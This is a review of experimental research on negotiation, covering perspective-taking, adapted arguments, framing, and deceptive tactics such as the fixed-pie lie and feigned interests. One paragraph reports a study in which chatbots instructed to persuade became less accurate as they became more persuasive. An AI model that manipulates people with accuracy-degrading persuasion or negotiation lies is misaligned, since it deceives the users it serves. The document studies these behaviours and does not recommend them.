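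Competition had the opposite effect here from its effect on reactive egoism. In groups with a shared reward, people who claimed more credit tended to want less further contact, and this tendency was stronger among those who had considered the other members. When members had competed for individual rewards, the tendency disappeared and, if anything, reversed. Caruso and colleagues' explanation is that a member who does little gets an undeserved benefit from a shared reward, but makes a competition easier for the others to win. Each combination of conditions had fewer than twenty people, so the result needs repeating.

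None of these people went on to bargain. In a negotiation, a business partner who had done 40 per cent of the work in a firm of four might start out content, then become dissatisfied when someone suggested thinking about the other three, who had done 15, 20 and 25 per cent.

### Arguing from an opponent's values

Perspective-taking can also make people less open to an argument. Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019; described in Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind*, 2019) recruited 484 politically active Reddit users. Participants rated their support for universal health care from 0 to 100, then prepared to debate it with a 22-year-old man from Ohio who held the opposite political views. The man did not exist, and no debate took place.

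All participants had to produce arguments for the side they opposed. Half also had to imagine the man's life, experiences and feelings, and to argue as he would. Those who only produced arguments moved an average of 1.52 points towards the other side, compared with 0.39 for those who also took his perspective. The perspective-takers also said their arguments fitted their own values less well (3.27 on a seven-point scale, against 3.53).

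Catapano and colleagues attribute this resistance to a mismatch of values. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open to Their Beliefs*, Catapano says that people were quite good at the task and wrote arguments the other side might really use, but those arguments appealed to the other side's values. Someone who cares most about personal freedom may find a reason based on freedom to support public health care, but will probably give an imagined opponent a reason based on equality, and then find it unconvincing.

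The difference also appeared in a repeat of the experiment with 998 people. A further experiment, with about 1,200 people, tested the explanation by changing whose perspective participants took on a universal basic income. People who only produced arguments moved 5.51 points, and those who took the perspective of an opponent with a different ideology moved 1.72 points. Those who imagined someone who shared their ideology but disagreed about basic income moved further than either group.

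This is good evidence that the imagined person's ideology matters, but weaker evidence that values alone explain the effect. Rucker raises the possibility that people also dislike disagreeing with their own political side. The shifts were small, at most a few points out of a hundred in the groups for which Kellogg Insight gives figures.

In many negotiations such resistance would do no harm. A candidate can trade holiday for bonus without adopting the recruiter's view of holidays. Resistance matters more in disputes that can't be settled until someone changes their mind, such as the lawsuit in which both sides were optimistic. It may be another reason why listing the weaknesses in one's own case seemed to help more there than writing the opponent's case, though nobody has tested this.

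### Why the results conflict

Perspective-taking may help when there is a trade to find and backfire when there is not. The petrol station sale and the job offer both contained such a trade, but the bowl of chocolate chips did not. The island results of Trötschel and colleagues partly support this idea, because perspective-taking clearly helped selfish pairs only with the islands that the two sides valued differently. A lack of trades can explain why perspective-taking fails to help, but not why it made the bakers and fishing groups greedier. The fishing groups also had plenty to gain from cooperating, since a collapse would leave all of them worse off.

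Another possibility is that the outcome depends on whether the expected selfishness is real. Taking more is reasonable self-protection if rivals will take all they can, but a harmful mistake if they would have held back. Epley and colleagues' experiments support the claim that expecting selfishness leads people to take more, but it is still conjecture that correcting a false expectation would stop them. Researchers could test this directly by telling some participants what the others planned to take. Negotiators already get some of this information while bargaining, because one who expects the worst may then receive a reasonable offer.

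The chance to talk cannot explain the difference by itself either. The fishing groups talked for 25 minutes and overfished anyway, while the transport players, who communicated only by making and choosing proposals, asked for less after taking the others' perspective. When people take the other side's perspective may matter more. The fishing groups considered the others' views after the conference had ended, when they could no longer ask about them. The buyers in the petrol station exercise received their instruction before they met the owner and could use it to decide what to ask. No experiment has compared the same instruction before and after a conversation, so this too is a guess.

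The experiments also differ in whether people needed anyone's consent. The fishing groups and the bakers could take what they wanted without it, but a recruiter needed the candidate to agree, and a transport company that demanded too much could be left out of the deal. Expecting others to be greedy could therefore lead people to take more when they can act alone and to ask for less when they need the others to agree. This would explain both the fishing and the transport results, although neither experiment was designed to test it. If it is right, advice to take the other side's perspective is riskiest where the parties negotiate a limit that nobody can enforce, such as a fishing quota, and each then decides alone how much to take.

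## Experiments comparing adapted messages with direct argument

Very few experiments seem to have compared adapted argument with direct argument in a live negotiation while keeping the offer the same. The closest dates from the 1960s, when the psychologist David Johnson had some negotiators restate their opponent's case and others rebut it. Later researchers have mostly tested only one of the two approaches, for example by comparing direct argument with no argument. Many persuasion experiments compare the two, but their participants had nothing to bargain over.

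### Restating the opponent's case

In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who studied conflict, proposed that each side in a dispute should state the other's case to the other's satisfaction before arguing its own. He thought people who felt understood would feel less threatened and so would listen better. The encyclopedia article *Rogerian argument* traces the technique to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers and credits Rapoport with bringing it into research on conflict. Many people now know it as the first of "Rapoport's Rules", a list by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In a note reproduced in *Rapoport's Rules*, Dennett says the wording is his own, from memory of a lost correspondence with Rapoport.

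*Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961) accepts Rapoport's principles for disputes between individuals but argues that they are hard to apply even there. As evidence, it cites Rapoport's own comments on the author's work in the same journal issue, which fell well short of those principles.

An adapted argument has to do more than restate the other side's case. A recruiter who says "you need cash because you are about to move" has shown some understanding of the candidate but has not argued for anything. Restating the case is still a useful test, because a negotiator who can't do it will struggle to argue in the other side's terms.

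Deutsch (1966), in *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries*, describes Johnson's experiment, which Deutsch supervised. The participants were 80 male school and college students. Each believed that a group of four had elected him to represent it in a dispute over a civil lawsuit. Paired negotiators each began by presenting their own group's position for five minutes. In half of the pairs, each then spent five minutes presenting the opponent's position, a technique known as role reversal. In the other half, each spent those five minutes on a rebuttal. All pairs then negotiated for thirty minutes, during which the role-reversal pairs had to keep reversing roles.

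The researchers led everyone to believe that the two positions were incompatible, but for half of the negotiators both positions could be right at once. Johnson and Deutsch expected role reversal to help these negotiators by clearing up the misunderstanding. Where the positions really conflicted, they expected it to do harm by removing what Deutsch calls "benevolent misunderstandings". In the job exercise, a candidate and a recruiter who restate each other's views will discover that they both want San Francisco but disagree about salary as much as they feared.

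Johnson found that negotiators who reversed roles understood the opponent's position better than those who gave rebuttals. This is consistent with Eyal and colleagues' finding that imagining another person's perspective doesn't improve accuracy. Johnson's negotiators had just heard the opponent explain his position and had to repeat it in front of him, which is closer to perspective-getting. However, role reversal made negotiators feel better understood only when their positions were compatible. When they were incompatible, it made them feel less well understood.

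Role reversal did not have the predicted effect on agreement. Deutsch lists ten measures on which it was expected to do better with compatible positions and worse with incompatible ones. This pattern did not appear in the number of agreements, the willingness to compromise, the negotiators' evaluation of the negotiation, or four other measures of how they behaved and judged each other and themselves. It did appear in private attitude change and in how similar the two positions and the two people seemed, but only among negotiators whom the experimenter had rated as highly involved or as good at the task. Those ratings came from watching the discussions, so random assignment does not make the highly rated groups comparable. Each combination of conditions also contained only ten people.

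Deutsch reports that negotiators who were better at role reversal were more likely to reach agreement. This may mean that the technique works when people do it well, but people who can restate an opponent's case convincingly may already be better negotiators.

Muney and Deutsch (1968) studied the same question in *The effects of role-reversal during the discussion of opposing viewpoints*. Writers on bargaining have cited their paper and Johnson's as evidence that role reversal can jeopardize agreement by revealing too much about what each side wants. Johnson's results, at least as Deutsch summarizes them, support this only weakly. They show that role reversal can leave opponents feeling less understood and, in some groups, further apart, but they don't show that it clearly reduced the number of agreements.

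Johnson's later experiments looked at how negotiators restate the other side's case. Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes report in *Influence Strategies* that an accurate restatement made the listener feel understood and more willing to make concessions. A warm one made the listener see more similarity between the two sides and trust the speaker more, but it also reduced the speaker's influence. Pruitt and colleagues suggest that people concede less when the other negotiator seems sympathetic to their position, because they think they are winning. For example, if a house buyer speaks warmly about the seller's love of the garden, the seller may conclude that the buyer will pay extra for it.

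If this explanation is right, a negotiator should restate the other side's case accurately without sounding ready to accept it. Pruitt and colleagues added that the negotiator must make clear that he or she will not easily give up essential positions. They expected warmth to work better when the two sides are not competing, but at the time nobody had tested role reversal in that setting.

### Reasons attached to a first offer

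People argue directly without anyone telling them to. Maaravi, Ganzach and Pazy (2011), in *Negotiation as a Form of Persuasion*, asked students to play the seller of an apartment and e-mail a first offer. Of the 31 who replied, 72 per cent added reasons for their price, even though they believed the buyer had read the same description. Two leading negotiation books recommended giving reasons, but Maaravi and colleagues knew of no test of this advice in a negotiation.

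One theory is that an apartment seller who gives reasons for a price can make the buyer offer less. The buyer takes a price on its own as information about what the seller wants, but sees a price with reasons as an attempt to persuade, and so starts looking for objections. If these are easy to find, the buyer ends up thinking about the apartment's faults and lowers the offer.

In three experiments, people played buyers replying to a message from a scripted seller. In the first, the seller asked for $190,000. Half of the messages added that the apartment was unique, with a renovated building, an elevator and a nice park nearby. All the buyers read the full description and then solved a word puzzle, but only half could see the description again when the offer arrived. In another, the only reason the seller gave was that the price was fair. In the last, the seller named no price and asked the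 buyer to make an offer.

| Seller's message | Average reply without reasons | Average reply with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| $190,000, description in view | $147,279 | $139,737 |
| $190,000, description no longer in view | $136,867 | $145,429 |
| $182,000, "a fair price" | $156,786 | $146,826 |
| No price named | $141,289 | $134,346 |

Reasons lowered the buyer's offer in every row except the second, where objections were harder to find. Calling the price fair made no significant difference when the seller asked for a moderate $132,000, but it lowered the buyer's offer by almost $10,000 when the seller asked for $182,000, which was more than a similar apartment would have cost elsewhere.

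The first two rows support Maaravi and colleagues' theory less clearly than they appear to. Among buyers who received no reasons, those who could reread the description offered about $10,400 more than those who could not. The theory does not explain this difference, which is larger than the effect of adding reasons in either row. The contrast between the rows therefore depends partly on this unexplained difference. The two later experiments are more convincing because they do not rely on that contrast.

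The paper also reports a live negotiation in which 56 pairs bargained by e-mail over a pharmaceutical plant. Without a deal, the seller could break up the plant and sell it for 17 million shekels, and the buyer could replace it for 25 million. Either the buyer or the seller made the first offer. Half of those who went first had to give a reason for their offer in their own words, and the others could send only a number. The table shows the average price in millions of shekels among the 43 pairs who reached a deal.

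| First offer made by | Price only | Price with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| Buyer | 19.9 | 21.5 |

When the first offer came without reasons, the price was 4.5 million higher if the seller made it than if the buyer did. Giving reasons for the offer reduced this difference to 0.6 million. It also increased the average number of objections recipients raised from 1.2 to 2.3.

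Reaching a deal also mattered to these negotiators. Of the pairs in which the first offer included a reason, 87 per cent completed a deal, compared with 70 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .13), and some of the pairs without a deal had simply not finished negotiating. Still, giving reasons may have made a deal more likely but less profitable for the person who gave them. The average price among successful pairs would not show this trade-off.

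The experiments also cover only negotiations over price. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, confirms that going first brings an advantage, but finds that the effects of first offers shrink as negotiations involve more issues. When the advantage is smaller, giving reasons for an offer can do less to reduce it. Ambitious first offers led to better prices for those who made them, but also to more impasses and less satisfied recipients, apparently because the offers made recipients angry. It would be useful to know whether giving a reason reduces that anger, since that might justify accepting a somewhat worse price.

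None of this shows that an adapted argument would have done better. The scripted reasons were facts the buyer already knew, or an empty claim of fairness. Maaravi and colleagues suggest that new and favourable information may help if the recipient sees it as information rather than pressure. Adapted arguments often contain such information. For example, a candidate who says a full bonus would make a short holiday acceptable tells the recruiter something new about the candidate's priorities. If this works better than saying that other firms pay as much, the difference may be due more to the new information than to the appeal to the recruiter's concerns.

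A recruiter who recognizes an adapted argument as an attempt to persuade may look for objections just as hard. In the negotiation over the plant, people wrote their own reasons, but the researchers did not report which ones appealed to the counterpart's interests. *How Does Adding Argument into First and Second Offers affect Buyers' and Sellers' Behavior?* still describes a significant gap in knowledge about which arguments people use when negotiating online.

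### Giving the other side credit for a concession

A negotiator can also adapt the explanation for a concession. In *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, Ward, Disston and colleagues (2008) tested this with 39 students who strongly supported legalizing marijuana. Each met another student who opposed it and was secretly working for the researchers. The experimenter said a polling firm would pass on the pair's recommendation to the California legislature, but only if they agreed on a single proposal.

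After five minutes of discussion, the participant rated ten possible compromises from 1 to 7. Most combined limited legalization with something for its opponents, such as stiffer penalties for hard drugs. The opponent then offered a compromise that the participant had just rated 4, or "somewhat attractive". In one condition, she said she had come with a different proposal but had changed it "in light of what you said during the discussion". In the other, she said that this was the proposal she had prepared before they met. (Men negotiated with a male opponent.)

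| | Proposal prepared in advance | Proposal credited to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the proposal | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Felt they had influenced it (1 to 7) | 3.25 | 4.26 |
| Liked the opponent (1 to 7) | 5.10 | 5.68 |

This is one of the few experiments that held the attractiveness of the offer constant and changed only what the negotiator said about it. Participants were more willing to accept the proposal when the opponent gave them credit for it, although they did not find it significantly more attractive and still thought it was mediocre.

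The evidence is fragile because its statistical significance depends on an adjustment. In groups this small, a difference as large as the one between 40 and 63 per cent would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Ward and colleagues obtained a highly significant result (p = .0075) only after adjusting for how strongly each participant had supported legalization beforehand. The adjustment is reasonable, since the strongest supporters were more common in the group that received credit and were presumably less inclined to compromise.

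The comparison condition was also unusually discouraging. The opponent listened to the participant for five minutes and then made it clear that nothing the participant said had mattered. Some of the difference between the groups may reflect annoyance at this. A third group that received the offer without explanation would have shown how much. Both groups had the same opportunity to talk, so letting people have their say was clearly not enough to persuade most of them.

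Ward and colleagues found that liking for the opponent partly accounted for the higher rate of acceptance, but feeling influential and thinking the concession was large did not. This is surprising because the approach was meant to make people feel influential. But participants rated how much they liked the opponent after they had decided, so some may have liked her more because they had just agreed with her.

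The statement was also untrue, since the opponent was following a script. A negotiator who has changed an offer after listening to the other side can honestly say so. Someone who always pretends to have done so may get the same effect until the other side notices. Ward and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment in which negotiators felt more responsible for the outcome, and more satisfied, when an opponent started with extreme demands and then compromised than when the opponent started lower and never moved. Actual concessions can give people the same sense of influence without any explanation, though inflating an opening demand for this purpose is not very honest either.

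### Gains, losses and good manners

Negotiators can describe the same terms as a gain or a loss. If the maximum bonus is 10 per cent, a candidate might think of a 6 per cent bonus as 6 percentage points more than nothing or 4 points less than the maximum. People who think in terms of losses tend to concede less. In *Effects of Gain-Loss Frames in Negotiation*, De Dreu, Carnevale and colleagues (1994) also examined the counterpart's frame and reported that negotiators may adopt it.

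This complicates the advice to use the other side's language. If a candidate keeps talking about what they would lose with a lower bonus, a recruiter who talks the same way may sound understanding but will keep both of them thinking about losses. The recruiter might do better to describe the package as a gain and hope the candidate does the same.

A proposal can emphasize what the recipient will get or what they will give up. The recruiter can say "I'll give you the full bonus for twenty days of your holiday" or "I want twenty days of your holiday for the full bonus". Roman Trötschel, David Loschelder and colleagues compared such offers and requests in eight experiments, published in 2015 as *Procedural Frames in Negotiations*. Recipients were more reluctant to concede when they received a request than when they received an offer of the same exchange. Senders, by contrast, conceded less when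 they made an offer. Negotiators therefore did better when their proposals emphasized what they were providing. The effect appeared in sales, in exchanges without a buyer or a seller, and among primary school children.

This is some of the clearest evidence that wording affects bargaining when the terms stay the same, which standard bargaining models do not allow for. But it is only loosely related to understanding a particular counterpart. A recruiter who knows that people dislike giving things up could use the same wording with every candidate, without insight into any of them.

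Adapting to the other side's manners has more obvious limits. In *When in Rome?* (1991), June Francis had Americans respond to accounts of Asian business negotiators who adapted to American behaviour to different degrees. Moderate adaptation by a Japanese team improved the response, but heavy adaptation did not improve it further. The participants judged descriptions of a meeting and had no deal of their own at stake, so the experiment measured impressions rather than agreements.

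One possible reason is that heavy adaptation looks calculated. Pruitt and colleagues report that people usually like those who share their attitudes, but not when they suspect the other person of faking agreement to win them over. The more a visitor copies, the more reason the host presumably has to wonder why. Another possibility is that people expect foreigners to behave somewhat differently and feel uneasy when they do not.

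### Arguing from the other side's values

Persuasion researchers have tested adapted arguments much more directly. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer study moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy by appealing to the values of the people who oppose it. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they first asked people to write arguments that would persuade the other political side. Only 9 per cent of liberals who argued for same-sex marriage appealed to conservative values, and 8 per cent of conservatives who argued for making English the official language of the United States appealed to liberal ones. Most appealed to their own side's values or made no clear moral argument.

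Reframed arguments were more persuasive when the researchers supplied them. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help poor people escape disadvantage. Negotiation research lacks comparisons like these, which keep the policy the same and change the reason given for it.

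Moral reframing is one kind of message matching, in which a message reflects some characteristic of its audience. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) combined 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives, such as their values or goals. On average, matched messages were slightly to moderately more persuasive. The tests covered attitudes, intentions and behaviour, often on subjects like health or consumer products, where the sender and audience were not bargaining with each other.

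An adapted message can do better than an unadapted one for reasons other than the adaptation. Pruitt and colleagues review neurolinguistic programming, a theory that people think mainly in images, sounds or feelings, and that therapists gain influence by using the corresponding words. In one study, clients improved more when the therapist's words matched their supposed preference than when the words did not refer to any of the senses. But words that matched a sense other than the preferred one also did better than neutral words. Pruitt and colleagues think any phrase such as "I see" or "I feel" may help, whatever the client's preference. Without the mismatched group, the improvement would have seemed to come from matching. The same error could arise in a negotiation experiment if the adapted arguments were more vivid or better written than the direct ones.

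Adaptation did less well in conversations with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Personalizing the conversation with facts about the individual increased the change in attitudes by less than one percentage point on average. Models told to give plenty of facts and evidence were about 27 per cent more persuasive than models given a basic instruction to persuade. Models told to use moral reframing were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction.

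These findings do not refute Feinberg and Willer's, because a carefully prepared argument aimed at people with known values differs from one that a model improvises in conversation. The model may also have reframed arguments poorly or used less evidence when it did so. The comparison does show that adapting an argument can have a drawback, since each sentence about the other side's values takes the place of one that might have given them a new fact. Relying on facts instead of understanding the other side is also risky, because the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

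Reframing can be especially sensitive when a dispute is over something people refuse to trade for money. Records of real disputes offer better evidence about such cases than experiments on readers do.

### Changing an opinion and winning a concession

Most of these persuasion experiments measure whether people change their answer on a scale, but a negotiator needs the counterpart to accept different terms. The argumentation theorists van Laar and Krabbe distinguish persuasion, which tries to settle a disagreement on its merits, from negotiation, which seeks a compromise. Either can succeed without the other, but they often go together because, van Laar and Krabbe argue, offers and counteroffers carry implicit arguments.

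A recruiter may be convinced that the candidate deserves a 10 per cent bonus and still offer 6 per cent, because the budget is tight or the candidate seems likely to accept it. A recruiter who thinks bonuses are a waste of money may grant the full 10 per cent because the candidate will accept a short holiday in return. Ward and colleagues' participants similarly accepted a compromise that they found no more attractive than before.

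Changing an opinion matters more in a dispute like the lawsuit in which both sides were optimistic and could not settle until one revised its forecast of the verdict. Once a bargaining zone exists, further persuasion on the merits may matter less than what each side believes the other will accept.

Showing sympathy can therefore hurt a negotiator. A warm restatement may improve the listener's opinion of the speaker but also lead the listener to expect more concessions. A persuasion experiment would show only the first effect, because the reader has no concessions to hold out for. Johnson's experiment recorded both private attitudes and public positions, and Deutsch reports that changes in public position depended on whether the two positions were compatible, not on role reversal. Johnson's negotiators also believed that they represented a group, so those who had privately changed their minds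 still had a reason not to give way.

A personal stake can also change what makes an argument persuasive. Pruitt and colleagues describe a study in which students read a case for a compulsory examination. The students responded to the quality of the arguments if the examination would begin the following year, but to the credibility of the source if it would begin only after they had graduated. Negotiators normally care about the outcome, so an argument that appeals to their values without giving a good reason may persuade them less than it would a reader with no stake in the policy.

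Negotiators also have a financial reason to resist persuasion. A reader who moves five points on an attitude scale loses no money, but a negotiator who admits that the other side has a good argument may lose thousands of dollars. A buyer who agrees that an apartment is beautifully renovated, for example, will find it harder to justify a low offer. Participants in Maaravi and colleagues' experiments may have found objections partly because they were looking for reasons to pay less.

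### What the comparison shows so far

The evidence for adaptation is strongest for understanding the other side and weakest for profit. Johnson's negotiators learned more about an opponent's position by restating it than by rebutting it, but no experiment described here shows that an adapted argument gets better terms than a direct argument for the same offer. The closest result on agreement comes from Ward and colleagues, who tested 39 people and used a comparison condition that may have annoyed the half assigned to it.

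The evidence against direct argument is also narrower than it looks. In Maaravi and colleagues' work, sellers lost money when they repeated what the buyer already knew and did better when they gave no argument. A negotiator who wants to avoid provoking objections can therefore just state the price, without working out what the counterpart values. Adapting the argument is more promising when it tells the counterpart something they did not know, such as which concession would make the deal possible. But that information could also help if stated plainly, and negotiation researchers have not yet tested whether putting it in the counterpart's terms adds anything.

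## Experiments on deceiving a counterpart

A lie helps a negotiator only if the counterpart believes it and responds in a way that benefits the liar. Both depend on what the counterpart already thinks and wants.

In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) give an example in which a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5. The woman values apples at $10 each and has no use for oranges. If both are honest, a fair split gives her two apples and him the rest, which is worth $20 to each of them. But if she says she likes all fruit equally, giving her the three apples and him the three oranges looks fair. She then gets $30 and he gets $15. The joint gain rises from $40 to $45, so a researcher who measured only joint gain would count the lie as an improvement.

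Gratch and colleagues use the term "fixed-pie lie" for pretending to have the same priorities as the counterpart. They cite a proof that this is the most profitable lie when the liar knows how the counterpart ranks the issues, the issues are equal in size, and the counterpart will accept any deal that looks fair and efficient. The lie is also easy to believe, because it fits the fixed-pie assumption that many negotiators start with.

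In the job exercise, the candidate could claim to care mostly about holiday, as the recruiter does. A 10 per cent bonus with 10 days of holiday would then give the recruiter 3,000 points and appear to give the candidate 2,600, when the candidate would really get 4,400. The honest full trade gives each of them 4,000, so the candidate gains 400 points by lying and the recruiter loses 1,000. Only a candidate who understands the recruiter can tell this lie. One who thought the recruiter cared most about the bonus would have no reason to lie, because claiming the same priorities would be telling the truth.

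Liars usually have to learn the counterpart's priorities first, and Gratch and colleagues assume that people reveal these only in exchange for similar information. This makes early lies risky. Someone who claims to like apples best, and then learns that the other side likes them least, must either take the apples or admit the lie. In computer simulations, the fixed-pie lie did best once the liar knew the counterpart's full ranking, but honesty did better at some earlier points.

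Gratch and colleagues also tested the lie on 75 people online. Each imagined negotiating over a basket of fruit, read a conversation with an opponent and received an offer. Everyone received the same offer, and only the opponent's statements about their own preferences differed.

| What the opponent said | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer (1 to 5) | Trust in the opponent (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
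| Falsely claimed the same preferences | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Described their preferences truthfully | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The truthful opponent did worse because telling the truth revealed that they were keeping most of the gain from trade. The experiment therefore compares a liar with someone open about making a greedy offer. An honest opponent who made a fair offer might have done as well as the liar.

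### Feigning an interest

The recruiter's sham concession over San Francisco is a related trick that works on compatible issues. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that participants in a laboratory simulation used it in 28 per cent of negotiations. Some misstated their preference, while others concealed it when the counterpart made a favourable offer, as a recruiter would by staying silent while the candidate "gave in" on San Francisco.

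Negotiators with individualistic motives were more likely to use the trick. It was less common when both sides realized they wanted the same thing, which suggests that an accurate view of the counterpart can protect people as well as help them deceive. Those who used it got good results, but O'Connor and Carnevale report that negotiators' aspirations predicted these results better than the accuracy of their perceptions did. Knowing what the counterpart wants may make the trick possible without determining how much a negotiator gains from it.

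People can also pretend to care about something they don't. The Program on Negotiation's *Will you behave ethically?* describes an experiment by Mara Olekalns, Christopher Horan and Philip Smith in which students negotiated an employment contract. Each student had one issue worth no points to them, and the researchers counted trying to trade on that issue or claiming to value it as deception. Students who believed they had strong alternatives to a deal were more deceptive than those who believed they had none.

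This definition of deception is strict. A recruiter who doesn't care about the starting date, but knows that the candidate does, can ask for something in return for agreeing to the date the candidate prefers. This is the most extreme form of logrolling, and it becomes an outright lie only if the recruiter claims to care about the date.

Gratch and colleagues suggest testing whether an interest is real by offering the reverse deal. If the woman really likes all fruit equally, she should be just as happy with the three oranges. Unzueta's advice to make several offers at once relies on the same idea. The test is riskier on a compatible issue, because a candidate who calls the recruiter's bluff by accepting New York might have to move there.

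### Rivals and collaborators

Perspective-taking may also change how willing people are to deceive. *From Glue to Gasoline* (Pierce, Kilduff and colleagues, 2013) argues that it amplifies the relationship people already have, encouraging goodwill between people who are cooperating but leading competitors to behave unethically to protect themselves from exploitation.

In one of their experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, 70 MBA students recalled someone they had either competed or cooperated with, then imagined negotiating with that person. Some considered how they themselves would approach the negotiation, while others imagined the tactics the other person would use. Students who imagined the other person's tactics were more willing to use ethically questionable tactics themselves, but only if they had recalled a competitor.

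Another experiment measured behaviour. After similar exercises, 233 MBA students had four minutes to solve four anagrams. Two had no solution, so anyone who reported solving more than two was lying. Perspective-takers were more likely to exaggerate how many they had solved if they had recalled a competitor than if they had recalled a collaborator.

In a third experiment, which the Program on Negotiation describes, 358 people played an online game in which they decided how many of their points to contribute to a shared pool. They also told a simulated counterpart how many points they had received, and 91 of them lied. When the counterpart seemed competitive, people who had first imagined how much the counterpart would contribute, and why, were much more likely to lie than people who had focused on their own intentions.

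There is good evidence that such instructions can increase dishonesty between rivals, but the explanation is uncertain for two reasons. First, cheating on an anagram doesn't protect anyone from a rival, so the students may have become more competitive or less scrupulous in general, not just more defensive. Second, the first group of students imagined the other person's tactics, whereas the buyers in the petrol station experiment considered the owner's interests. Thinking about a rival's tactics leads people to expect tricks, much as the fishing groups in the experiment on reactive egoism expected others to overfish, but thinking about a rival's needs might not.

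The results also support the "amplifier" idea only in part. If perspective-taking also amplified goodwill, students who had recalled a collaborator should have become less willing to use questionable tactics. The first experiment found only that they did not become more willing.

Empathy seems to restrain unethical bargaining better than perspective-taking does. Cohen (2010), in *Moral Emotions & Unethical Bargaining*, reports two studies of how personality relates to disapproval of unethical tactics. More empathetic people disapproved more of misrepresentation, feigning emotions to manipulate an opponent, gathering information improperly and attacking an opponent's network of contacts. A tendency towards perspective-taking did not predict disapproval of any of these. A tendency to feel guilty predicted disapproval of false promises better than empathy did, and empathy no longer predicted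 it once the analysis included guilt-proneness. Cohen suggests that guilt deters private wrongs, while empathy deters wrongs that visibly hurt someone.

These studies measured what people said they disapproved of, and people who disapprove of lying may still lie. The Program on Negotiation's *Deceptive Tactics in Negotiation* describes two experiments that come closer to showing an effect on behaviour. Encouraging people to feel empathy for a counterpart led men to lie less, and encouraging competitive feelings led women to lie more. Each removed the difference between the sexes. The researchers concluded that negotiators should promote empathy "by taking and sharing perspective". Pierce's results suggest that taking a rival's perspective could backfire.

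Schweitzer, DeChurch and Gibson (2005), in *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception*, examined how competition relates to lying when the lie affects a counterpart's profits. In each of 111 pairs, the owners of two tour companies each decided how many tours to run in the same rainforest, from one to seven. Each extra tour earned a company $10,000 and cost the other company $20,000. If both ran seven tours, each earned $60,000, and if both ran one, each earned $120,000. One owner, the sender, chose a real number of tours and also wrote down a number to tell the other owner, who had offered to match the sender's number.

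In 63 pairs (57 per cent), the sender understated the number of tours. Senders planned to run 5.2 on average but claimed 3.3. The other owners were sceptical, but those who received a lie still expected about two tours fewer than the sender had planned. Among senders who ran more than one tour, and so had something to understate, deceptive ones earned about $97,500 and honest ones $76,500. The deceptive senders' counterparts earned about $55,100, and the honest senders' counterparts $86,300.

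The lie itself may explain only part of the deceivers' advantage. Under the game's payoff rule, these profits mean that deceptive senders ran an average of 6.1 tours and honest senders 4.7. The counterparts of deceptive senders ran 4.7 tours and those of honest senders 5.0. About two thirds of the deceivers' extra $21,000 therefore came from running more tours, which they could have done openly, and the rest came from their counterparts running fewer. However, running more tours openly might have provoked their counterparts into running more too, so this calculation may understate how much the lie earned them.

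Senders who described the conflict in more competitive terms lied more. Two raters scored the descriptions from 1 (entirely cooperative) to 7 (entirely about winning), and the odds of lying were 1.23 times as high for each additional point. But Schweitzer and colleagues measured these attitudes without changing them, so some people may simply be both more competitive and less honest. They also describe earlier research by Roy Lewicki and Spencer in which negotiators' own competitiveness did not affect how acceptable they found questionable tactics, but how competitive they expected the counterpart to be did. This earlier finding fits Pierce's results better than a simple link between wanting to win and lying does.

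More than half of the senders lied, which is a high rate. *Deception and price in a market with asymmetric information* notes that in many experiments most people pass up the chance to deceive someone. The tour game made lying unusually easy because the two owners were anonymous, dealt with each other only once and never spoke.

### Asking a direct question

A buyer who suspects that a seller is hiding something can ask about it. In *Curtailing Deception*, Schweitzer and Croson (1999) tested the effect of direct questions in one study of 80 people and another of 74 pairs. The questions reduced deception in the first study. In the second, they were particularly effective at preventing lies of omission (failing to disclose something important) but may have increased lies of commission (false statements).

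The second study helps to explain why both can happen. One of the simulations concerned the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, and *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports that buyers who did not ask directly never learned of the fault. A seller who can keep quiet has no need to lie. Once the buyer asks, some sellers tell the truth and others lie, so the buyer is more likely to learn of the fault but also more likely to hear a lie. A lie can do more harm than silence, because a buyer who has heard nothing about the hard drive may still lower the offer in case it is faulty, while one who has heard that it works perfectly may not.

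The wording of a question also affects what people disclose. In *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) compared three kinds of question. Someone renting an apartment could ask a general question ("How are the neighbors?"), one that assumes there is no problem ("The neighbors are quiet, right?"), or one that assumes there is a problem ("How noisy are the neighbors?"). In one study, questions that assumed a problem led people to disclose more undesirable behaviour at work than the other two kinds did. Another study found the same for undesirable information in face-to-face job recruitment meetings.

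Minson and colleagues attribute the effect to what the person answering infers about the person asking. A landlord who hears "How noisy are the neighbors?" may think that the tenant already knows something and will press for an answer, which makes lying seem riskier. The landlord's perspective-taking then helps the tenant, because a guess about what the tenant believes leads the landlord to answer honestly. That guess may well be wrong, since a tenant can ask the question without knowing anything about the neighbors.

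Such questions can also offend. In the last of their four studies, people thought less of someone who asked assertively about uncommon behaviour. Schweitzer and Croson had earlier recommended asking more direct questions, while Deepak Malhotra and Max Bazerman had recommended less direct and less threatening ones. In the experiments, direct questions were better for getting information, but a negotiator who also wants to be liked should probably ask them only about fairly common problems.

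### Misleading people with the truth

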